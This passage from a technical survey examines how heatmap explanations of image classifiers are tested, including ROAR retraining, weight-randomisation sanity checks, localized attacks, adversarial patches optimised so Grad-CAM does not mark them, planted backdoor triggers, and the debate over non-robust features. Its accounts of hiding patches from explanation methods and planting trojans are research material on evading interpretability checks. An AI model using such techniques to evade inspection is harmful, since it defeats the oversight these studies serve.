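Song, Cha and Seo found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) that the test also favours blurry heatmaps. Blurring a finished heatmap can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on CUB-200 bird photographs with equal areas removed, chosen without any heatmap.

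| Share of the image removed | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing a rectangle takes out whole parts of a bird, while a network can recover much of the content of scattered missing pixels from their neighbours. This may partly explain why the two best methods in the original study did well. Hooker and colleagues noted that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

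The shape of the removed area can also have the opposite effect, because a retrained network can learn to identify the class from the outline. For example, a heatmap that traces a bird precisely leaves a bird-shaped hole. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), the later test ROAD demonstrated this leak and, instead of retraining the network, filled the hole with values estimated from the rest of the image. ROAD still favours blurry maps, and blurring a map improved its ROAD score in 78 of the 81 comparisons by Song and colleagues.

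Retraining is poorly suited to testing explanations of attacks. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the test measures a series of new networks, so it reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about one particular network. A perturbation is computed against one network's weights and can lose much of its effect on a retrained copy. If removing the handle makes retrained networks worse at recognising mugs, handles are informative about mugs, but this doesn't show whether the attack on the original network acted through the handle.

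### Randomising the weights

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by randomizing a network's weights layer by layer, from the output down, and recomputing the heatmap each time. They also compared heatmaps from networks trained on correct labels with heatmaps from networks trained on shuffled ones. A heatmap that stays the same in these tests can't explain how training led to the network's decisions.

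The heatmaps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomised, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, although the correlation between the signed values of the old and new maps dropped to about zero. They concluded that looking at a heatmap is a poor way to judge whether it depends on the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated the test and found that every method it tried that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responded to randomisation.

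Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of the sanity check depends on the images used. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a trained and a random network may both respond mainly to the digit, so similar heatmaps are not evidence against the method. They combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into single images and trained a network to label only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the check.

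A high score on the randomisation test does not show that a method is faithful either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method that outputs random noise does extremely well, because two noisy maps have almost nothing in common. They also found that randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 can leave its logits strongly correlated with the original ones, since skip connections carry much of the signal past that layer. In that case, a faithful heatmap should also stay similar. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients in their occlusion tests, but worse in the randomisation test.

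The random-weights test is therefore best for detecting obvious failures. If a heatmap for "bird" on the attacked mug still marks the pointed part after all the weights are randomized, it is probably following the edges in the picture. If the map changes, it depends on the weights in some way, but it could still mark the wrong place. A similar control would suit HINT's localization test. A concept classifier trained on a network with random weights should be much worse at finding birds.

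### Baselines for a claim about an attack

When a restoration brings back the source label, the result is hard to interpret on its own because many other restorations might do the same. Four comparisons address the most common alternatives.

| Comparison | Alternative explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Restore random regions of equal area | Restoring any region of this size would weaken the attack |
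| Add random noise of equal size to the clean image | Any small disturbance has the same internal effect |
| Make the same measurement on the clean image | The pattern was there before the attack |
| Attack the same image towards other targets | The region matters because it supports the source class |

The random regions should match the tested region in compactness as well as area, because the results of Song and colleagues show how much shape can matter. They should also contain perturbations of similar $L_2$ size, particularly for attacks that concentrate their changes. Some of them should lie on the object, where changes tend to matter more anyway.

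Random noise used for comparison should match the attack under every norm that could matter. An easy way to do this is to keep the size of the perturbation at each pixel and randomize its sign. The noise then has the same maximum change, $L_2$ length and map of changed pixels as the attack (except where pixel values would leave the valid range), but it no longer follows the network's gradient. If a late layer responds as strongly to this noise as to the attack, the response gives little information about the target class.

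To compare targets, the experimenter can attack the mug towards "bird", "orange" and "bookcase" with the same limit on perturbation size. If restoring the handle hinders all three attacks equally, the handle probably matters because it is part of a mug. If it hinders only the attack towards "bird", the evidence for a bird-like feature is much stronger, though the experimenter still needs to check that the "bird" logit fell.

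The experimenter should use the explanation to choose the region before measuring any restorations. Otherwise, whichever region has the largest effect will always seem special. With 99 random controls, a region no different from them has a 1% chance of having the largest effect of the 100. A single image can pass this test by luck or because it is unusual, so a general claim about attacks needs the same comparison across many images, including those that fail.

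## Testing explanations on attacks whose location is known

Deletion, restoration and randomisation tests check a heatmap indirectly, because nobody knows beforehand which pixels it should mark. Experimenters can create a case where the correct answer is known by restricting an attack to one region of the image. If the label changes, the cause must lie in that region, and they can check whether a heatmap for the wrong label marks it.

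### A faint attack inside one region

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, tested three explanation methods in this way on the network Inception v3. They used 112 of their own photographs, so that none could have been in the network's training set. A program divided each photograph into regions by colour. The researchers then attacked up to ten of the largest regions, one at a time, using the basic iterative method and changing only the pixels inside the region. The target label was always "wolf spider". Discarding failed attempts left 608 attacked images. In one, the perturbation covers a single blossom and looks like random noise.

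Two of the methods were plain gradients and guided backpropagation. The other was LIME, which divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels), makes many altered copies, and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on them. Göpfert and colleagues took LIME's top superpixels, from 1 up to 20 of them, and the same number of top-ranked pixels from each gradient method. This gave 12,160 maps per method. With $P$ for the marked pixels, $C$ for the attacked region and $N$ for the number of pixels in the image, they computed

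$$J=\frac{|P\cap C|}{|P\cup C|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H=1-\frac{\operatorname{Ham}(P,C)}{N},$$

where $\operatorname{Ham}(P,C)$ counts the pixels that belong to only one of the two sets. They ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 on each comparison and averaged the ranks.

| Method | Mean rank by $J$ | Mean rank by $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 | 2.03 |
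| LIME | 1.36 | 1.38 |

LIME usually ranked first, but ranks don't measure how much of the region a method found. The paper plots the overlap for one image, where all three methods did much better than randomly chosen pixels.

For maps of equal size, the scores in both columns depend only on how many marked pixels fall inside the region, so they have to rank the methods in the same order, apart from ties. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation. $H$ can also be high for a poor map when the region is small. If the region covers 5% of the image, a map that marks nothing scores 0.95.

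The shape of the attacked regions probably helped LIME. They were connected areas of similar colour, and LIME marks whole areas of that kind, while gradient maps consist of scattered pixels. Blurring the gradient maps before choosing the top pixels would show how much of LIME's lead comes from this difference.

### What changed the label and what supports it

Changes in the attacked region caused the new label, but most heatmaps are meant to show which pixels support that label now. Suppose that before an attack, the region contributes 1 to the "wolf spider" logit and the rest of the picture contributes 5, while the "flower" logit is 8. The attack raises the region's contribution to 4, so the "wolf spider" logit becomes 9 and the label changes to "wolf spider". A faithful heatmap for "wolf spider" would give 5/9 of the credit to pixels that the attack never touched.

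Göpfert and colleagues recognise that unattacked pixels can contribute to both labels. One remedy is to compute the "wolf spider" heatmap for the clean image too and subtract it from the attacked image's heatmap. In the example, this leaves 3 in the attacked region and 0 elsewhere.

### A patch that Grad-CAM does not mark

A visible adversarial patch, which overrides an object by adding strong evidence for another class, should be easier to find. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2019) placed a patch in a corner of each image, away from the main object. Each patch covered 8.2% of the image and was aimed at a random wrong class. They measured how much of the Grad-CAM heatmap for that class lay inside the patch. They then computed new patches that were also optimized to keep Grad-CAM from highlighting them.

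| Network | Ordinary patch: target label | Ordinary patch: heatmap inside | New patch: target label | New patch: heatmap inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The VGG-19 figures come from 50,000 ImageNet photographs and the others from 5,000. A completely even heatmap would have 8.2% of its total inside the patch, so the heatmap no longer highlighted the new patches. The new patches worked less often than ordinary ones, particularly on VGG-19. The method also succeeded on a network trained with supervision meant to improve its Grad-CAM maps. The share inside the patch fell from 37.9% to 3.2% on that network, and the attack succeeded no less often. An unusually faint area in the heatmap can still reveal a patch, so the researchers also computed patches that made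 the heatmap more even. These produced the target label for 83.5% of images, with 15% of the heatmap's total inside the patch.

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably show the cause of a prediction. This is right about pixels, since only those in the patch had changed, but Grad-CAM may still have been correct about the late layer. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 average their last feature map over all positions, so the gradient of a logit is the same at every position. Grad-CAM computed on that feature map therefore gives each position's contribution to the logit, apart from a constant and the negative contributions, which it sets to zero. If only 8% of the Grad-CAM map lies over the patch, most of the positive evidence for the target was at other positions.

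The patch could have added evidence at distant positions, because their receptive fields include it. It could also have lowered the logits of competing classes, which a heatmap for the target class doesn't show. The mistake would then be to enlarge the late-layer map and treat it as a map of pixels. Recording the logits of both classes at every position, with and without the patch, would show which of these happened.

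A method that alters the pixels directly was harder to mislead. It slides a small black square over the image and maps how far the target's score falls at each position. On the network with the additional supervision, the new patches reduced the share of this map inside the patch from 80.4% to 31.6%, which is still almost four times the share expected if the map were spread evenly over the image.

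### Planted triggers

Researchers can also train a network so that the correct explanation is known in advance. They add a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and relabel those images as a chosen class, so that the network learns to output that class whenever the trigger appears. This association is called a backdoor or trojan.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 networks and tested seven heatmap methods. They drew a box around the area each heatmap marked and measured its overlap with the trigger (again as shared area divided by combined area). They also restored the clean pixels inside the box and counted how often the true label returned. The two measures could disagree. For a trigger 20 pixels wide in the corner of ResNet-50's images, Grad-CAM's box had an overlap of only 0.16, but restoring the pixels always brought back the true label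 because the box was large enough to contain the whole trigger.

With a 60-pixel trigger in the same corner on VGG-16, the area marked by plain gradients had an overlap of 0.27 with the trigger, and restoration worked for only 24% of images. The marked area tended to follow the trigger's edges, and the unrestored part could still produce the wrong label. In one AlexNet example, the box matched the trigger almost perfectly, but the few pixels left unrestored still produced the wrong label.

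The whole trigger may not be the correct region for a heatmap to mark. If a network has learned to respond to any corner of a yellow square, a heatmap that marks one corner may be entirely faithful and still get a low overlap score. *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes evaluating heatmaps with planted triggers that generalise less.

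Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers of three kinds in a ResNet-50. Four were small pictures pasted onto the image, such as a smiley face. Four were styles applied to the entire image, such as the texture of elephant skin. Four were ordinary objects already present in photographs. For example, the network classified a picture containing a fork as a cicada.

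Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on the pasted pictures, in this network and a VGG-19, by correlating each heatmap with the known location over 100 images. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, consistently beat the baseline, an edge detector. Occlusion suits a compact trigger well, but they warn that it has trouble with very small features, large features and sets of features.

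A harder test withheld all images containing the trigger. Nine methods synthesised or searched for pictures that would make the network output the target class, and 100 people per method had to pick the true trigger from eight options. Even the best methods led people to the right answer less than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The generator-based patches from Casper's earlier work were among the best. No method worked on the style triggers.

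Casper and colleagues point out that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find. A good score therefore shows that a method can find one strong, deliberately taught association, but is weaker evidence that it can find the weaknesses a network acquires in ordinary training, which PGD exploits.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the same idea to hidden layers. It uses knowledge of the trigger to find a direction in a transformer's activations that represents the backdoor, then tests the direction by using it to remove the backdoor. This checks a claim about what the network computes without depending on how a heatmap assigns credit to pixels.

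### From a compact patch to a faint perturbation

A method that finds a patch may fail on an ordinary PGD perturbation even if it is perfectly faithful. In the earlier linear example, a pixel with value 0.5 and weight 0.01 contributes 0.005 to the target's margin. The attack changes that contribution by 0.0003, or 6%, so a heatmap of every pixel's exact contribution would look nearly the same before and after, although the label has changed. A patch can turn a black pixel white and change its contribution from 0 to 0.01, which is much easier to see.

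Covering small areas doesn't help much either. Restoring 100 of the 10,000 pixels to their clean values reduces the attack's total effect from 3 to 2.97. If the attack may change every pixel, the correct region is the whole image, so $J$ is the fraction of pixels that the heatmap marks, and a random map gets the same score as a faithful one of equal size.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, came closer to this case by planting invisible triggers computed separately for each image, as well as visible ones. To test a heatmap, they restored the pixels it ranked highest to their clean values and recorded how often the network still gave the target label. They tested the invisible triggers only on CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. They left out ImageNet because restoring randomly chosen pixels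 was enough to defeat the trigger on larger images, so the test could not have separated a good heatmap from a random one.

Methods based on a coarse late feature map can't resolve such a trigger, yet on the small images they did about as well as finer methods. This also suggests that the test wasn't very demanding. All the methods were better at lowering the target's logit than at recovering the true class's logit, so restoring the pixels did not fully undo the attack.

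Yang and colleagues separately tested their other kind of trigger, a blended pattern, and found that making it more visible did not make it easier to locate. Faintness may therefore not be the main obstacle, at least in a network trained to respond to the pattern. Experimenters could test whether compactness matters more by repeating the design of Göpfert and colleagues with a fixed number of attacked pixels, either in one block or scattered over the image.

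### Heatmaps that change while the output barely does

An attack can also change the explanation without changing the label. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) describe AttaXAI, an algorithm that perturbs an image until its heatmap resembles that of an unrelated image. It uses only the network's outputs and the heatmaps. They tested it on five heatmap methods and four networks, with 100 pairs of images for each setting. The label never changed, and the outputs for all classes stayed almost the same.

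It is harder to tell how closely the heatmaps matched. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the reported average squared difference per pixel is about $8\times10^{-10}$. This is not necessarily small, because if a heatmap's 50,176 values sum to 1, their average is only 0.00002, and the square of that is $4\times10^{-10}$. It would be more informative to compare the reported difference with the difference between the two images' heatmaps before the attack. The published examples do look alike, though Vitrack Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance didn't always make an attack more convincing.

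Plain gradients were generally the easiest to steer, and guided backpropagation was often the hardest. This resistance does not make guided backpropagation more faithful, because its maps barely depended on what the network had learned in the random-weights test, and a map that mostly follows edges is hard to change with a small perturbation.

*eXIAA* uses a simpler manipulation, faintly blending in pixels from an image of the class that the network ranks second, and compares the effect with that of random noise. It measures the change in a heatmap as the sum of absolute differences divided by the original map's total, so two maps with equal totals that don't overlap differ by 200%. The table gives the results for one moderate setting. DeepLIFT SHAP is an attribution method that compares an image with reference images and approximates Shapley values.

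| Network and heatmap | Heatmap change: attack | Heatmap change: noise | Confidence change: attack | Confidence change: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, gradients | 61% | 52% | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 53% | 50% | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| ViT-B16, gradients | 75% | 41% | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109% | 56% | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |

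On ResNet-18, noise changed the heatmaps almost as much as the attack did, so these maps are apparently unstable under any small disturbance. On the transformer ViT-B16, the attack changed them about twice as much as noise did, so the blended content mattered there.

### Unfaithful heatmap or changed computation?

The heatmaps in such results may still be right, because a network can reach the same output in a different way. Suppose a logit is the sum of evidence from the left and right halves of a picture. If a perturbation changes the left half's evidence from 6 to 0 and the right half's from 0 to 6, the logit stays at 6, but a faithful heatmap should move from left to right.

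In other cases the heatmap moves although the computation has hardly changed. Take a network with a single input $x$ and the output

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ has slope $1+10\cos(1000x)$. Near $x=0.5$, a shift of about 0.003 can change the slope from 11 to $-9$, while $f$ rises by only 0.003. A gradient heatmap would change from strongly positive to strongly negative. Yet setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output by about 0.5 in both cases, so the input's contribution is practically the same. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in $x$, but it is a poor description of what $x$ contributes to the output.

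Subramanya and colleagues also tested an attack that could change every pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. They compared Grad-CAM maps for the original label before and after the attack. The overlap with the clean map (1 for identical maps) was 0.77 after ordinary PGD and 0.64 when the attack also targeted the heatmap. They say these differences don't necessarily show that Grad-CAM is wrong, because pixels had changed everywhere, so they relied on patches.

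Covering the newly marked region in both the original and the manipulated image can distinguish between the explanations. In the two-halves example, covering the right half does not lower the logit before the perturbation but lowers it by 6 afterward, so the network now depends on that half. If covering the region has the same effect in both images, the heatmap has changed without a matching change in what the network uses. If averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image restores the original heatmap, the heatmap probably changed because of a rapidly varying slope like the one in the formula.

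Swapping the changed hidden activations between the two runs and repeating the covering test would also show whether those activations cause the network's new dependence on a region. The published results for AttaXAI and *eXIAA* cover images, heatmaps and outputs, but not hidden layers. The noise results for ResNet-18 suggest that the heatmaps are unstable, while the results for the transformer are compatible with either explanation.

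The result is less ambiguous when the label changes but the explanation does not. *Birds look like cars* (2025) studies networks designed to be interpretable, many of which justify a label by comparing parts of the image with learned examples. A planted backdoor can make such a network give a new label with the original explanation. Since the output changed, the computation must have changed too, so the unchanged explanation leaves out whatever caused the new label.

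## Whether attacks use real features of the target class

A planted trigger predicts a class only because an experimenter added it to the training images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that ordinary photographs already contain faint patterns that predict the class. On this account, networks learn these patterns because doing so improves accuracy, and attacks work by changing them. If this is right, a perturbation towards "bird" contains a pattern that distinguishes birds from other things in photographs, even though people can't see it.

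### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is also robust if it stays useful after an attacker has changed every image in the most harmful way allowed:

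$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

For example, suppose that pictures of birds and mugs have 10,000 pixels each. Half of the pixels, scattered over the image, average 0.501 in birds and 0.499 in mugs, and the other half do the reverse. Each pixel also varies independently from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of the first half minus the sum of the second is then a feature that averages $+10$ for birds and $-10$ for mugs, with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign gives the right class 84% of the time. Yet an attacker who changes each pixel by 0.002, half a brightness level, can shift the feature by 20, which is enough to move it from the bird average to the mug average. The feature is spread over the whole image, has no outline, and is too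 faint for a person to see.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real perturbations contain such features:

1. They trained a network on ordinary images.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and used PGD to make the network output it.
3. They relabelled each attacked image with its target. To a person, the new dataset looks like a collection of mistakes, such as a dog labelled "cat".
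4. They trained a new network on this dataset alone and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

They used CIFAR-10 and nine broad classes from ImageNet. The $L_2$ limits allowed a change of about 2 brightness levels per value if spread evenly. In one version they picked each target at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every image of one class received the next class in the list as its target. Ilyas and colleagues report these accuracies on the ordinary test images:

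| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. (The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories in the nine classes.)

The new network recognised clean photographs of cats, so the perturbations towards "cat" must have had something in common with those photographs. If the perturbations had exploited only accidents in the first network's weights, the new network could have learned to detect those accidents, but that would not have helped it recognise cats in clean photographs.

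The fixed-target version is the harder test because every training image of a given class has the same wrong label. If every horse is labelled "ship", a network that learned from the visible animals would call clean horses ships. The new network gave the shifted class for 16.2% of test images and the true class for 43.7%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from what a person would see.

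Ilyas and colleagues also computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, whose output rarely changes under such small perturbations. With fixed targets, the new network classified only 5.8% of test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the shifted class. Adding an arbitrary small gradient-based pattern is therefore not enough to make the new network accurate.

Others have repeated the result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones on CIFAR-10. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random targets on five medical datasets and beat chance on all of them, with 59% on tissue images, for example, where chance is 11%. When they corrupted the test images with noise, blur and similar changes, accuracy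 on most of the datasets fell to barely above chance. Evidently, a pattern can predict the class well on images like the training set but barely predict it on slightly different ones.

### Traces of visible features

Even when attack targets are chosen at random, a new network can still learn to use robust features. Suppose a robust feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the visible animal does not predict the label. But attacks towards "cat" raise the feature slightly and attacks towards "dog" lower it, so the new network can learn that higher values mean "cat". This rule classifies clean images perfectly, since their values are $+1$ and $-1$.

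Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. Trained on the random-target images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. More complex robust features could leak more. With fixed targets, the linear classifier scored 6.8%, below chance, so the fixed-target experiment is much better evidence for non-robust features. Goh's findings are also a reason to discount the medical results somewhat.

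*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that perturbations contain features people can identify, which would partly explain why networks learn from them. If so, networks should learn more from perturbations with clearer shapes. Park and colleagues found the opposite when they repeated the random-target experiment on their ten ImageNet classes. Networks trained on ordinary perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, while those trained on universal perturbations, with their visible dog heads and mushrooms, reached 23.2%. Accuracy had already dropped to 34.3% when each perturbation had to work on 16 images, well before recognisable shapes appeared. Part of the drop may come from repetition, because a network can memorise a few repeated patterns without learning anything general.

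The division into visible and invisible features may also be too simple. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, present evidence that some non-robust features respond to the same patterns in the data as robust ones. So a perturbation that looks like noise could act on a feature that detects something a person would recognise in ordinary photographs.

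### Attacks that teach nothing about the target

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fool one network and no others. Each step moves the image in the direction

$$-\Big(\nabla_x L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i,x,s)\Big).$$

The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the target $t$. The second pushes ten other networks $f_i$, trained in the same way from different starting weights, towards the source class $s$. Nakkiran then tested the attacks on a newly trained network and used them to repeat the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10.

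| Attack | Fools attacked network | Gives target on a new network | After relabelling: true class | After relabelling: shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always succeed, but a network trained on them learns only the wrong labels. So an attack can work without adding any features that predict the target class on clean images.

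The second term strengthens the evidence for the source class, which predicts the shifted label in the fixed-target experiment. This might partly explain the accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8%. Crawford and colleagues also ran the experiment with random targets, where the source class is unrelated to the label and so can't lower accuracy in this way. Accuracy was 11.3%, about the same as guessing, so Nakkiran's conclusion holds.

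A toy problem supports the same conclusion, because the network's vulnerability came from overfitting and the data had no non-robust feature to exploit. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones after giving 10% of the training images the wrong label. A simple linear rule separates the two classes even if every pixel changes by up to 0.9. But the network had also fitted the wrong labels, and pixel changes of 0.01 were enough to flip its prediction for almost every test image.

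In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing bugs from networks will therefore not remove the vulnerability. They add that networks trained on adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks also don't learn to classify ordinary images, as they would expect if transfer depends on shared features. This defence is fair, but the claim is much weaker than the original paper's title suggests.

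They also point out that their fixed-target network relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. This is not true in general, because in Nakkiran's run with PGD under the $L_\infty$ limit, the new network predicted the shifted class more often than the true one.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) treats the relabelling result as distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its outputs. Engstrom and colleagues accept this but argue that copying could produce an accurate classifier only if the first network's features were already useful. Gorton and Lewis suggest another explanation, based on interference between overlapping features.

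### Which kind of attack is more common?

Crawford and colleagues tested which of the two kinds PGD usually finds. They trained four extra copies of each network and measured how much an attack on the original changed the copies' average output on an image. They then divided this change by the typical difference in output between clean images of the source and target classes. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 means that it affects only the network it was made for. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

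| Size limit (brightness levels) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% |

Nearly all attacks on ordinary networks also affected the copies at a limit of 8 levels, which is common in research, but most did not at a limit of 1 level.

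A low score doesn't prove that an attack didn't use real features, because the score depends on probabilities. If the source class leads the target by 10 logits in every copy and the attack halves that lead, the source's probability against the target falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%, so the score would be close to zero. Some of the apparent bugs at small limits may therefore be small changes to shared features, in images where the attacked network had a narrower margin than the copies.

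Results for sharpness-aware training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights, nevertheless suggest that the distinction between bugs and features is real. This training cut the share of network-specific attacks, but the average $L_2$ change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61. Sharpness-aware training thus seems to remove bugs without affecting the features, while adversarial training affects both.

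### Do the features help under other kinds of training?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help a network however it is trained. They used networks trained with labels to build datasets of robust and non-robust features, again by relabelling altered images. They then trained other networks on these datasets without labels, using three methods: contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of one picture similar activations; masked-image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Finally, they tested how well a linear classifier could predict the class from each network's activations.

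On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, models trained with labels kept 64.5% of their normal accuracy with non-robust features, while models trained by diffusion kept only 14.1%. With robust features, they kept 88.0% and 86.1%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four training methods kept 30.7% of its normal accuracy with non-robust features and 79.1% with robust ones. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between models trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

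In the reverse test, non-robust features taken from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning and 18.7% under training with labels. Learning without labels can therefore use non-robust features too, but not the same ones that training with labels uses.

How much this counts against Ilyas and colleagues depends on the meaning of "real". Their definition requires only that a feature predict the class on ordinary images. In the example of birds and mugs, the class accounts for about 0.01% of the variance of each pixel. A network that fills in missing pixels can ignore such a pattern with almost no increase in error, but a classifier can use it to reach 84% accuracy. Poor results under other training methods show only that those methods don't pick up the pattern, which still predicts the class. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats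 whether such features are real aspects of the world as a philosophical question, which accuracy figures alone may not settle.

Another part of the original argument has held up less well in replication. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust dataset" that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on it gave 48% accuracy under small $L_2$ attacks, compared with 4% for training on the original images, so they concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the data. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, attacks of 8 brightness levels reduced the accuracy of a network trained normally on the robust dataset to 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. The first network had apparently built new non-robust features from the "robust" images. Filtering the data helps against weak attacks, but it can't replace adversarial training.

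### Local shapes, textures and non-robust features

The evidence from *HINT* neither establishes nor refutes this account, because a bird classifier that activates on the pointed part of a mug could be responding to a beak-like shape or to a faint pattern that ordinary training has linked to birds. The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain information about the target, but not what that information looks like or where it is. A non-robust feature could even be a small shape, if a tiny change can create or erase it.

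In *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022), faint perturbations changed a network's feature map everywhere when the changes were averaged over 1,000 images, while patches mainly changed it near where they sat. This average doesn't show whether each faint perturbation had a widespread effect, because it would also look diffuse if each one altered a single spot that differed from image to image.

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed texture in pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, while people followed shape. Such research is sometimes taken as support for non-robust features. In later tests by Burgert and colleagues, conventional networks depended more on small local shapes, which fits the local-shape explanation better.

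Neither finding settles whether attacks use real features of the target class, because texture and robustness are different properties. Zebra stripes, for example, are a texture, but changing pixels by 2 brightness levels won't remove them. The research does show that networks and people can use different evidence for the same label, which makes it less surprising that networks would use patterns people can't see.

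Adversarial training seems to make networks depend more on larger shapes, because they can't rely on easily reversed patterns. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) cut images into tiles and shuffled them, and adversarially trained networks generally lost more accuracy than ordinary ones. Mouton and colleagues found that avoiding those patterns lowers accuracy on clean images, with adversarial training reducing it from 88.6% to 76.1% on the tissue dataset. The patterns can also cause errors on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies test images of this kind on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to misleading non-robust features.

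### Predictions that could separate the explanations

| Test | If attacks alter parts shaped like the target | If attacks change non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Try the attack on another network | It works if that network recognises the target by the same small shapes | It works if that network has learned the same features |
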